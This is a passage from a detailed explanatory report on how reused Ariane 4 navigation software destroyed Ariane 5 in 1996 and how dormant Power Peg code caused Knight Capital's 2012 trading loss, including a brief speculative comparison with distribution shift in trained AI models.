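# Reused and dormant code failing in new operating contexts: Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

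## What failed in the two accidents, and what are reused and dormant code?

Reused code is software written for one system and then used in another. Dormant code is no longer used but remains on the system and can still run if something calls it. Large programs contain plenty of both, usually without harm. But in 1996, navigation software reused with little or no change brought down the first Ariane 5 rocket, and in 2012, dormant trading code cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

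### The two accidents

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 from Kourou, French Guiana, carrying four research satellites. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the rocket lost both of its inertial reference systems (SRI, from the French), the units that measure its orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. A number in it had grown too large for the space available to store it, and each unit shut down in response. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the second unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, broke up and self-destructed, destroying the satellites.

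Knight Capital Americas handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. On 1 August 2012, SMARS began sending orders that no customer wanted, and it continued for about 45 minutes. Knight had just installed new code on SMARS, but a technician had missed one of the eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code started Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

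The evidence on Ariane 5 is unusually strong. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the inquiry board that Lions chaired for the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES. The board recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna around the launch pad, read out their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation. The main source on Knight is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them, but they are detailed down to the individual server.

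### Reuse, operating range and latent defects

Ariane 5's trouble began with software reused from Ariane 4. Lions describes the two rockets' SRIs as practically the same, particularly in their software, which had never failed in this way on Ariane 4. But every component has an operating range, which is the set of inputs and conditions under which it has been shown, or is merely assumed, to work. Early in flight, Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, which took the software outside its range.

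The fault was an old latent defect, meaning a fault that does no harm until particular conditions arise. Power Peg had one too. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had already traded for a customer, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. The change had broken Power Peg, but this did no harm for seven years because nothing called it.

Latent defects make a clean record less reassuring than it looks. Aircraft makers have to address this formally when they want to rely on software that is already in service. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that before citing such a record as evidence, an applicant has to consider, among other things, the usage and environment behind it and any code that did not run during the period. Ariane 4's successful flights were weak evidence that its software would work on Ariane 5, which flew a different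 trajectory. Power Peg's nine years without incident were no evidence that it was safe to run, because it was dormant throughout them.

### Dead and deactivated code

Two more terms often come up in discussions of these accidents. People use them loosely, but the aviation industry defines both fairly strictly in DO-178, a standard for aircraft software that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE maintain together. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and replaced DO-178B of 1992. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following the standard is one acceptable way to satisfy the agency about aircraft software, but not the only one. The standard doesn't cover rockets or brokers, so only its definitions are useful here.

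Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code [XYQ]”*, a draft for an international standards group, quotes the DO-178B definitions. Dead code is code that cannot run in any operational configuration of the target computer and does not trace back to any requirement. In Keaton's example, a program sets a variable to 0 and then tests whether it equals 0. Any code for the case where the variable is not 0 is dead, because that case never occurs.

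Deactivated code is code that the designers either never meant to run in this product, such as a leftover part of an older component, or meant to run only in certain configurations, for instance when a hardware pin or a software option enables it. There are good reasons to include some deactivated code. Keaton mentions library functions that a particular application does not need and diagnostic code that has no role in normal operation.

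DO-178C changed both definitions, but not in a way that matters for the two accidents. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, the revisers added a list of things often mistaken for dead code, corrected "numerous misconceptions" about deactivated code, and introduced a third term, extraneous code. The list of exceptions can only narrow the definition of dead code, so it does not make anything dead code that wasn't already dead code under DO-178B.

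Power Peg was not dead code, since it ran, and the SEC found that it had remained "present and callable" the whole time. It comes closer to deactivated code, because Knight chose in 2003 to leave it on the servers. However, Johnson's *Software Development* reproduces a DO-178B item that requires the design description of a system containing deactivated code to explain what prevents anyone or anything from enabling it. Knight had no such safeguard. "Dormant" is therefore the better word for Power Peg, which almost exactly fits a phrase in Keaton's draft, code "which is believed to be dead, but which is inadvertently executed".

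### Why the Ariane routine was neither dead nor dormant

The routine that failed on Ariane 5 performs platform alignment, a calculation before launch that finds the vertical and the direction of north so that the SRI has something to measure from. It was doing necessary work minutes before the accident. It was also designed to keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because of a requirement from Ariane 4. Some popular accounts say that dead code caused the accident, but the routine was not dead code in the aviation sense. If it had been, it could not have run, and this fault could not have stopped the SRIs.

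What the routine lacked was any purpose in flight. Lions is clear that its results mean something only before lift-off, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency's own summary, describes it in the same way. The Ariane 4 requirement did not apply to Ariane 5 at all. So those who call the routine dead are onto something, in that nobody could have justified those 40 seconds from Ariane 5's own needs. But a routine that runs on schedule for no good reason is a different problem from one that lies unused until something wakes it. (The schedule would have ended the routine about ten seconds after the moment at which it failed.)

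The label is easier to defend under a wider definition. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats "dead" and "dormant" as the same thing, and includes code that executes but whose result nobody uses. The alignment routine was in that state after lift-off, though not before. But this definition obscures the fact that such code can still have effects while it runs, including an error that stops everything around it, as happened on Ariane 5.

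The term chosen for the code affects the remedy. NASA advises removing dead code where possible, after checking that no other process depends on it. That would have been good advice for Power Peg. But if the Ariane engineers had deleted the alignment routine, their next rocket could not have found north. Lions recommended switching the function off at lift-off and, more generally, running no software during flight unless the flight needs it.

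### Overflow and exceptions

The error on Ariane 5 was a form of integer overflow. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, which limits the range of values. A signed integer can be negative, and one with 16 bits holds values from -32,768 to 32,767. Overflow occurs when a calculation or conversion produces a whole number outside the range.

Ariane 5's software converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that resembles scientific notation, to a signed 16-bit integer, which has a far smaller range. A value of 30,000 would convert correctly, but 40,000 is too large for a signed 16-bit integer. Some systems keep only the last 16 bits and continue without warning, which turns 40,000 into 40,000 - 65,536 = -25,536. Others, including the SRI, raise an exception.

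An exception is a signal that a program raises when it cannot complete an operation normally. Programmers can write a handler for it, which might substitute the largest permitted value or fall back on another method. The conversion that failed had no such protection. The specification required the SRI to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and stopping the processor. Lions therefore blames the shutdown as well as the overflow. In his board's view, the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's attitude, and the decision to stop the processor proved fatal.

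### Redundancy and common-mode failure

Stopping a faulty unit is reasonable if a healthy spare can take over. Providing such spares is called redundancy. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs, one in control and one running alongside it, and the main computer would switch to the second if the first reported a failure.

If each unit failed on one flight in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same flight once in a million flights (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Independence is a reasonable assumption for random hardware failures, such as a broken component or a bad solder joint, and Lions found that the Ariane programme had designed its error handling for failures of this sort. Software faults in the two SRIs were unlikely to be independent, because the units had identical hardware and software and were on the same rocket. A flight path that stopped one was going to stop the other, so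 the chance of losing both to such a fault was practically the chance of losing one. The standby unit failed first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when units that are supposed to be independent fail from one shared cause.

Knight had almost the reverse problem. Its eight servers were supposed to be running the same code, and they were not.

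### Flags

That difference between servers led to an accident because Knight had reused a flag, a stored or transmitted value that tells a program which function to run. A flag can be as simple as "yes" or "no", and its meaning depends entirely on the code that reads it. This one had once started Power Peg, and Knight now used it to start the new function. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, which would have left the flag with only one meaning. Instead, "yes" started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

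Dormant code can also start running without a flag. Keaton describes how this happens in programming languages that let several functions share a name. A developer may believe that one of these functions is out of use, but it can still be the best match for a call under the language's rules, in which case it runs instead of the function the developer intended.

### The proposed comparison with trained models

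Some of this may carry over to artificial intelligence. Developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model with an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, over many examples, until the model's outputs score well. They can then test it only in situations that they have thought of or can reproduce. Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. As with Ariane 5, a behaviour can pass every test under the old conditions and fail under new ones, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. The comparison with Knight is more speculative. It holds only if a model can keep a behaviour that it no longer shows, as the eighth server kept Power Peg, and a later change made for other reasons can bring that behaviour back.

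## How did software that worked on Ariane 4 destroy Ariane 5?

The calculation that failed on Ariane 5 had no part in steering the rocket. However, it ran on the same two processors that measured the rocket's attitude, and the same error-handling rule applied to both jobs, so when the calculation failed, the measurements stopped too.

### How Ariane 5 steered

Each SRI contained laser gyros, which sense rotation, and accelerometers, which sense changes in speed. These sensors were fixed to the body of the rocket (a "strap-down" platform), so a computer inside the SRI had to calculate from their readings which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. The SRI sent the results to the main computer over a shared data line, the databus.

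The main computer ran the flight program and steered the rocket by swivelling three nozzles, one on each of the two solid-fuel boosters and one on the Vulcain main engine. Swivelling a nozzle pushes the rocket's tail sideways, which turns the whole vehicle. The computer depended entirely on the SRIs for its attitude data.

There were two main computers as well as two SRIs. On this flight SRI 2 was in control and SRI 1 was on standby.

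### From ignition to break-up

Controllers stopped the countdown seven minutes before ignition because of poor visibility and resumed it when the weather cleared. The main engine ignited at 09:33:59 local time. Engineers call this moment H0 and count from it. Most of the times below come from Lions. The times for lift-off and nozzle movement come from ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a notice the agency issued two days after the accident. The time for the start of guidance comes from *Ariane-5* (1997), an article by de Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's Ariane department.

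| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| H0 − 3 s | Both SRIs enter flight mode, and a 50-second period of continued alignment begins |
| H0 | The main engine ignites |
| H0 + 7.5 s | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| H0 + 25.7 s | The rocket reaches a set speed and guidance begins |
| H0 + 36.7 s | SRI 1, the standby unit, stops |
| About 0.05 s later | SRI 2, the active unit, stops |
| H0 + 37 to 39 s | The nozzles swing to their limits and the rocket tilts sharply |
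| H0 + 39 s | The rocket breaks up and self-destructs |
| H0 + 47 s | Alignment would have ended |

The flight was normal until the SRIs stopped. De Dalmau and Gigou give the rocket's speed after 30 seconds as Mach 0.53, slightly below the predicted 0.56 but within the specification. Unexpectedly high speed therefore did not cause the software failure. The planned trajectory would have led to the same failure, probably slightly sooner.

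During the climb, the alignment routine in both SRIs was still computing a value called the horizontal bias (BH), which was rising. At H0 + 36.7 seconds, BH passed 32,767 in SRI 1. Converting it to a 16-bit integer raised an exception called an Operand Error, and the unit shut down.

SRI 1's failure did no damage by itself, because the main computer was taking its data from SRI 2. But SRI 2 failed in the same way almost at once. The main computer should then have switched to SRI 1, but SRI 1 had already stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

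The Lions report does not explain why the standby unit failed first. If BH rose steadily from lift-off and took about 30 seconds to reach the limit, a difference between the two units of less than 0.2% in how fast it rose would have been enough to produce a gap of 0.05 seconds.

When SRI 2 stopped, it put a diagnostic pattern on the databus, and the main computer read part of the pattern as flight data. As attitude data, those numbers meant that the rocket had turned well off course, so the computer ordered a large correction for a deviation that had not happened. The booster nozzles swung over first, and the Vulcain's followed. Furniss, reporting for the trade magazine Flight International, gives the limit for the booster nozzles as six degrees.

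It is less clear why the computer accepted the pattern. The design allowed a working SRI to replace a failed one, but Lions describes no provision for losing both. In July 1996, ESA announced corrective measures that included a review of how the launcher managed double failures, which suggests that the agency also saw a gap there.

The rocket was travelling at 857 km/h, at an altitude of about 3,500 metres, when the nozzles moved. It turned to meet the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the force of the air pulled the boosters away from the main stage. This broke the links between them, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. The rocket was then about 4 km up and 1 km from the launch pad.

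The order in which the units failed also made the investigation harder. Ariane 5 could transmit the details of an SRI failure from only one unit, whichever failed first. SRI 1 failed first, so the failure record for SRI 2, whose output had sent the rocket off course, existed only in that unit's memory, somewhere in the debris. According to de Dalmau and Gigou, almost a hundred people searched the debris over several weeks, using helicopters and amphibious vehicles, and looked first for the parts that the investigators needed.

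Other accounts differ from the board's in some details. FlightGlobal, the website of Flight International, gives the gap between the two failures as 20 milliseconds. *A Bug and a Crash* (Gleick, 1996), a New York Times Magazine article, describes the number that overflowed as the rocket's sideways velocity, but it was a different value related to that velocity. *Logiciels* (Berry, 1996), a talk by a French computer scientist, says the software converted from 32 bits instead of 64. These differences don't change the story much, but the board's version is preferable because the board examined both the source code and the recovered computer memories.

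### Why the value grew too large

Platform alignment assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place, so the routine treats any movement the sensors register as sensor error and corrects for it. BH indicated how precise the alignment was over time. After liftoff, the routine treats the rocket's real motion as sensor error. The Lions report describes the alignment function as "totally disrupted" in flight.

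BH therefore had no meaning after lift-off on either rocket, but on Ariane 4 it was small enough to convert. Furniss counts 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with this type of SRI, and Lions found that on Ariane 4's trajectory BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, with an adequate margin.

The board published no values for BH, so these numbers are invented to show how the margin could disappear. Suppose that on Ariane 4, BH rose steadily from zero at lift-off to 9,000 after 40 seconds, when alignment ended. It would have risen by 9,000 / 40 = 225 per second and reached only 27% of the available range, so an engineer would have had little reason to worry.

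Suppose BH rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, which builds up five times faster on Ariane 5. (The factor of five is the only real measurement in this example.) BH then rises by 5 × 225 = 1,125 per second and passes 32,767 after 32,767 / 1,125 ≈ 29 seconds. If nothing stopped it, it would reach 45,000 by the time alignment ended.

The real failure came about 30 seconds after lift-off, but the close match is not evidence of anything, because 9,000 is a convenient choice and the real curve was probably not a straight line. The example does show that the outcome depended heavily on the starting margin and on how long alignment ran after lift-off. If BH had reached only 6,000 on the old path, it would have reached 30,000 on the new one, and the conversion would have worked. With the original 9,000, stopping alignment 25 seconds after lift-off would have left BH at 28,125, which is also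 safe.

Alignment had only about ten seconds left to run when the error occurred. Andre Van Gaver, head of ESA's Ariane 5 programme office, put the remaining time at eight seconds in an interview with FlightGlobal. He said that if the rocket had lasted that long, the flight would probably have succeeded and "we would have been none the wiser". He thought it fortunate that the error appeared on the first launch rather than later, in commercial service.

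### Why alignment continued after lift-off

The 50 seconds made sense on Ariane 4. A normal alignment took 45 minutes or more. The SRI went into flight mode 9 seconds before H0, and 5 seconds before H0 the launcher began certain operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers held the countdown between those two points, they could in principle restart it quickly, but only if the SRI did not need a full realignment.

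The designers solved this by letting alignment continue for 50 seconds after flight mode began, because the ground equipment needed about that long to take back full control of the launcher after a hold. FlightGlobal traces the feature to planned launches of the SPOT Earth-observation satellites, whose orbits allowed only short launch windows, so a 45-minute delay could postpone a launch to another day. The requirement was more than ten years old by 1996. Ariane had used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

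Lions argues that even on Ariane 4, the possibility of a countdown hold justified running the routine only until lift-off. Berry suggests that somebody thought it simpler and safer to leave the code running than to stop it in the middle of a launch. He does not know where this judgement came from, but he does not find it stupid. For Ariane 4 it seems reasonable, because an extra command at lift-off could itself go wrong and the routine did no harm on that rocket.

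Ariane 5 prepared for launch in a different sequence and did not need the feature. Its countdown on 4 June did include a hold, but this came seven minutes before ignition, when the feature had no role. The programme kept the feature "for commonality reasons", according to the board. Lions presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. Van Gaver told FlightGlobal that the programme also wanted to save money, and decided in 1990 or 1991 to use as many Ariane 4 components as possible.

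These reasons are compatible, and neither is foolish. Changing working software can introduce faults, as when moving one piece of code at Knight broke Power Peg. But an unchanged program can also behave differently if its inputs change. The engineers avoided the risk of adding a new error to the alignment routine, but they put the old routine on a rocket where its inputs would be much larger.

### Why the conversion had no protection

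The programmers knew that conversions of this kind could fail, but each check takes processing time, and they aimed to use no more than 80% of the SRI's processor capacity. So they analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might cause an Operand Error. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they had reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

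Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, defend the choice to omit the check. They argue that the analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory and became wrong only when the trajectory changed. In their view, programmers may omit a check for something they have proved impossible, since a program that checked for everything would never do any useful work.

This is right as a general principle, but it gives the original analysis too much credit. Lions found that when the designers decided not to protect BH, nobody had analysed or fully understood what values it could take after lift-off. The board also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. The conclusion held for Ariane 4, as its successful flights bear out, but the designers do not seem to have proved it.

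A proper proof would have had to state its assumptions, including a maximum horizontal velocity or something equivalent, which an engineer on Ariane 5 could have compared with the new trajectory. Instead, the engineers inherited three unprotected conversions, with no reference in the source code to the reason they were unprotected. The justification was in a very large body of separate documents. Lions describes the assumption as obscured from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

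Berry finds it odd that anyone would leave code unprotected to save processing time when deleting the code would have saved more. That is a fair criticism of Ariane 5, which kept the unprotected routine despite having no use for it after lift-off. But the designers made the decision for software that also had to serve Ariane 4, where the option of restarting a held countdown was worth some processor time.

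Several partners, at different contractual levels, had agreed on which variables to protect. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's specification, which is a large part of why no test exposed the fault. The chairman of CNES, Alain Bensoussan, told Furniss, "We are all at fault." In *La défaillance du vol 501 d'Ariane 5*, Le Lann treats the accident as a failure of system engineering and considers it inappropriate to blame the software engineers. The facts mostly support him, since Sextant Avionique, which made the SRI, could hardly have designed for a trajectory that its specification left out.

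### Why an unimportant error stopped both units

Nothing in flight needed BH, so a wrong value from the overflow would probably have done no harm. If the SRI had kept the last 16 bits and carried on, as some computers do, the alignment routine would have produced meaningless values for another ten seconds and then ended on schedule. Programmers ordinarily consider this worse behaviour because it hides the error, but the rocket would very likely have survived.

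The shutdown rule applied to any exception, whether it came from the attitude calculation or from a leftover part of the alignment routine. An SRI that has shut down in flight cannot easily work out its attitude again, so the unit could not return to service during the flight.

The rule guarded against damaged hardware, which may cause a processor to keep producing plausible but wrong results. A main computer acting on them could steer the rocket off course. Berry describes a space industry principle that a failure is not serious as long as something detects it, and he calls this perfectly rational for mechanical parts.

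But the rule made sense only for hardware faults. The board thought the programme had treated software as correct until shown to be faulty, so a detected exception looked like a sign of broken hardware, even though the hardware in both units was fine on Flight 501.

The rule to stop a faulty SRI also failed at its purpose, which was to keep bad data away from the main computer. SRI 2 had good attitude data until it stopped, and the shutdown itself put misleading numbers on the databus.

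The overflow destroyed the rocket only because alignment was still running, the specification turned any exception into a shutdown, both units ran the same software, and the main computer treated a diagnostic pattern as attitude data. Gleick's summary of the accident, "One bug, one crash", is too simple, as the rest of his article makes clear. Of the four conditions, the shutdown rule seems the most serious weakness. Removing the alignment routine from the flight would have prevented this particular error, but any other unhandled exception in both units would still have left the rocket without guidance.

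### The satellites and the cost

The rocket was carrying ESA's four Cluster satellites, which were to study the magnetosphere (the region of space dominated by the Earth's magnetic field) and its interaction with particles from the Sun. The mission needed all four because, as Schmidt and Escoubet explain in *Cluster*, they were to fly at the corners of a tetrahedron so that scientists could study small structures in three dimensions. Recovery teams found most of the pieces, but de Dalmau and Gigou report that none of the satellites could fly again.

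Estimates of the cost vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. In *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work*, published in the Independent, Wilkie (1996) put the combined cost of the rocket and its payload at around £500 million, or about $760 million at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in his article. Neither was insured. A research student who had hoped to use Cluster's data told him that no commercial insurer would cover the flight, and that "science got it cheap, but it was risky".

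The official figure is lower. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the financial impact at 288 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) through the end of Ariane 5's qualification test flights. Furniss reported in autumn 1996 that the failure would cost ESA more than $360 million, and Flight International wrote in 1997 of a "$366 million loss". All three figures are probably the same estimate, since 288 million ECU was worth about $366 million at the average 1996 exchange rate.

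That estimate does not seem to include the satellites. ESA planned to cover the estimated cost from the Ariane 5 programme, industry contributions and the income from a later launch, and it funded the replacement of Cluster separately. Flight International valued the four lost satellites at $500 million, and Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* gives the same figure for the Cluster mission.

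Replacing them cost less than that. ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997) puts the additional cost of a new mission at 214 million ECU. The agency saved money by building one of the four new satellites from spare parts and by choosing Russian Soyuz rockets, which were to launch them in pairs in 2000. Adding the 214 million ECU to the 288 million ECU for the rocket programme gives about 500 million ECU, probably the best single figure for the accident's direct cost to ESA and its partners.

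Flight International reported that recovering from the accident had taken $400 million from the budget for an improved Vulcain engine and contributed to a two-year delay in that project. Berry mentioned a cost of "five billion", presumably in French francs, but did not explain what it covered. The largest figure cited, the $7 billion in Wilkie's headline, is the cost of developing Ariane 5 over about a decade. The accident did not destroy that investment, because ESA went on to use the design.

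## Why did tests and reviews miss the Ariane fault, and what would have caught it?

The Ariane programme tested the SRI thoroughly and simulated complete Ariane 5 flights many times, but it never ran a real SRI through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. That test would very probably have exposed the fault before launch.

### What the programme tested

The Lions report describes four levels of testing for the flight control system. Engineers tested each piece of equipment by itself, then the main computer's software, then the assembled stages, and finally the whole system. At each level, they aimed to check what they could not check at the previous one.

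The software level of this scheme covered only the main computer. De Dalmau and Gigou explain that the programme used to treat a unit and its embedded software as a single item, so the SRI's software counted as part of the equipment. As a result, nobody studied it in as much detail as the main computer's software, and it appeared only in the list of functions that the unit had to perform.

The SRI did well in equipment-level tests, whose environmental conditions were harsher than engineers expected on Ariane 5, but no test took it through Ariane 5's countdown, sequence of events and trajectory. Lions attributes this mainly to the partners' agreement to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's specification, since suppliers test a product against its specification.

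Testing an SRI against a trajectory is difficult because no laboratory can reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all three directions. Engineers can instead feed the unit artificial accelerometer signals while a turntable rotates it as the rocket would turn. Lions concludes that such a test, by the supplier or at acceptance, would have exposed the failure.

The other main opportunity to catch the fault came at the Functional Simulation Facility, on the site of the Industrial Architect, the company responsible overall for how the rocket's systems worked together. Engineers there ran many closed-loop tests, in which the main computer commanded the nozzles, a model calculated how the rocket would respond, and the computer received the resulting sensor readings as its next inputs. The tests covered the planned trajectory, trajectories disturbed by the atmosphere or by the rocket's own performance,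 and recovery from equipment failures.

Much of the equipment in these tests was real, but specially written software stood in for the SRIs and supplied the data that a working SRI would have sent. The facility used a real SRI in some open-loop tests, where nothing fed back, but Lions understood these to be checks of electrical connections and basic communication over the databus.

So the facility had the trajectory but no SRI, and the supplier had the SRI but no trajectory.

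### The 1992 decision

The programme had originally planned to test with real SRIs in the loop. Engineers could mount the unit on a three-axis moving table, so that its gyros sensed real rotation, and inject only the accelerometer signals. This was accurate but expensive. They could instead inject both the gyro and accelerometer signals electronically, which was cheaper but only as accurate as the simulation behind it. Either method would have run the SRI's complete software.

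The programme chose the cheaper method, but reversed this in 1992 and left the real units out. Lions lists four reasons:

1. The SRI should count as fully qualified after its equipment tests.
2. The main computer's navigation depends on very precise SRI measurements, and the facility's electronics could not produce test signals that precise.
3. Engineers can simulate specific failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
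4. The SRI works in cycles of 1 millisecond and the facility's simulation in cycles of 6 milliseconds, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

The board considered these arguments technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that equipment tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such a critical unit. A system test also has to show that everything works together for the particular application.

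That seems right, and the reasons look weaker given the actual fault. Tests need precise signals to prove that a rocket will reach the correct orbit, but hardly need them to find an overflow. If BH is going to pass 32,767, slightly inaccurate signals will only make it do so slightly earlier or later. Lions would have accepted less accuracy in these tests and demonstrated the guidance's precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

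The need to simulate failures was a good reason to have a model, but engineers could have used it for the failure tests and real units to test an ordinary flight. A model also fails only in the ways its developers have thought of, and nobody had thought of an overflow that would stop both units.

The Lions report accepts that engineers may replace a unit with a simulator, but only after carefully checking that earlier equipment tests covered everything the simulator leaves out. The Ariane 5 equipment tests had not done so, and the programme team did not realise it.

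Eachus, in a Usenet discussion of the accident, said more bluntly that the programme skipped a requirements review because a full test was coming, then cancelled the full test because the software had not changed. He overstates his case when he claims that Ariane 5 had no tests or reviews at all, since Lions describes many of both. But he is right that each check relied on another. The system tests relied on the equipment tests, which relied on a specification that omitted the trajectory.

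After the accident, investigators ran the missing test on a computer, giving the SRI's software a simulated environment and the trajectory data from the flight. The simulation reproduced the chain of events that led to the SRIs' failure. The predicted trajectory, the only one engineers had before launch, would have caused the same overflow.

The claim that this test would have prevented the accident relies less on hindsight than most such claims, because the unit would have stopped even if nobody running the simulation suspected BH or knew it existed. However, the test had to include the end of the countdown, so that alignment was still running after the simulated lift-off. This may be why Lions says that a test at the facility "could" have detected the failure, but that a trajectory test of the SRI by itself would have done so.

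### Why the reviews did not help

Lions considers reviews, rather than tests, the programme's main defence. They took place at every level, involved all the major partners and, by his account, dealt successfully with "literally thousands of problems". He admits that design errors of this kind are hard to spot, but he counts the reviews as a contributory factor because the reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the SRI's software, notice that the tests could not reveal those limits, or realise what might happen if alignment ran during flight.

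Reviewers had little to alert them to the fault, because the SRI's specification did not mention any restrictions on use that resulted from its implementation, such as the largest value of BH it could handle. According to the Lions report, declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

He also recommended including reviewers from outside the project and having reviews consider "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". This suggests that reviewers may have checked only whether analyses had been done. The seven risky variables had been analysed, so such a check would have found nothing wrong.

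### Would a contract have caught it?

The best-known proposal for preventing the accident came from two computer scientists, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997). Bertrand Meyer had designed the Eiffel programming language. In *Design by Contract*, they call the accident a "reuse specification error" and reject several other explanations, including bad management, the choice of programming language and inadequate testing. They write that the requirement for BH to fit into 16 bits appeared in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code.

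They propose attaching a contract to every reusable piece of software. A contract includes preconditions, which must be true before the software runs, and postconditions, which the software must ensure are true when it finishes. In Eiffel, programmers write contracts into the program itself, so the computer can check them. The article's example is a conversion routine whose precondition is that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum.

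Jézéquel and Meyer think contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. Checking the contracts at run time could have caught the error during testing, or even in flight, although they doubt Ariane would have had the processing time to keep the checks on. They emphasize most the value of people reading the contracts, and think any competent quality team would have compared every use of the routine with its precondition and found the mismatch.

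Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagrees with nearly all of this. He was a flight-control software engineer at Lockheed Martin who had worked on the F-16 and F-22 fighters. His first objection is that the sample checks a value that is already an integer. Ariane's software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the software would have stopped before it reached the check. (Jézéquel and Meyer describe the original value as a 64-bit integer, which probably explains the slip.) The sample also has no lower limit, so it would accept -40,000, which does not fit into 16 bits either.

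Even choosing the maximum can be tricky, because programs often rescale a value to use the full range of available integers. In an example with invented numbers, Garlington stretches a bias between -25 and 25 over the whole 16-bit range, so that 20 becomes 26,214. The correct limit for the precondition is then 25, not 32,767, and a programmer who gets the scale wrong will write a precondition that doesn't protect anything.

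These errors are easy to fix and do not refute the general idea, but they show that a contract depends on its author's understanding of the range, which the Ariane engineers had misjudged. Because they believed that BH had a large margin, they might not have written a precondition for it at all.

Garlington's more serious objection is about the reviewers. The SRI's supplier did not have the trajectory, so its staff could not have worked out whether BH would stay below the limit. Someone from the prime contractor might have had the trajectory, but that company had taken part in the decision to leave it out, and the reviewer might even have been the person who left it out. Garlington sees no reason why someone with a long list of preconditions to check would have stopped at this one to question something all the partners had agreed on.

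The programme reused the SRI as a complete unit, so both the alignment routine that produced BH and the code that converted it came from Ariane 4. Jézéquel and Meyer write as if new Ariane 5 software had called an old Ariane 4 routine with an unsuitable value, but a reviewer checking one against the other would have compared two pieces of Ariane 4 software. The mismatch was between the SRI and the flight path. To make it visible, someone would have had to translate the limit on BH into a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity and put this in the SRI's specification. That is nearly the declaration Lions asked for, and it can be written in plain English.

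Automatic checking of preconditions would have helped even less. In testing, a precondition catches an error only if a test produces an excessive value, and no test would have done so without Ariane 5's trajectory. In flight, a violated precondition would have raised an exception and shut down both SRIs, just as the overflow did.

Garlington also thinks contracts have drawbacks. Checks take time to run, so removing them before flight changes the program's timing. In a system that depends on exact timing, tests run with the checks on can therefore miss faults. He had also documented cases of compilers (which translate source code into a form the computer can run) producing correct code with exceptions on and incorrect code with them off.

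Jézéquel and Meyer's replies weaken their original claim, though the two do not entirely agree. Jézéquel answered that the article was under two pages long and meant only to raise awareness. He called contracts neither sufficient nor necessary, and said the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Meyer still maintained that systematic use of contracts would probably have avoided the crash.

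Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, the language of the SRI's software, agreed that complete interface requirements are a good idea. But he found the argument for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", because almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the accident. Wes Groleau, an engineer at a defence company, would have accepted the argument if it had said "might have" instead of "probably would have". Robert White, who worked on embedded systems, said that aerospace companies already wrote specifications and tested against them, and that the crash happened because the programme did not fully do so. He is partly right, but the supplier did follow its specification, and the fault was in the specification itself.

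Contracts still have some merit, because the reasons for leaving BH unprotected were so hard to find in the project's documents. Ted Velkoff, another participant in the discussion, had once kept written conditions and the matching checks consistent by hand in a project of about 8,000 lines, and doubted that a large team would have the patience. If the language had forced the SRI's programmers to mark every unprotected conversion, a reviewer would have had a list of three variables to ask about. Jézéquel and Meyer were right that the limit belonged where people would see it, but a contract could not supply the figure to compare it with.

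### System engineering and changing risks

In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) defends the software engineers and disputes the board's conclusion that specification and design errors in the SRI's software caused the failure. He thinks the whole debate about software is misplaced, because if the designers had built the conversion as an electronic circuit with the same 16 bits, the rocket would have crashed in the same way, and people would have called it a hardware error.

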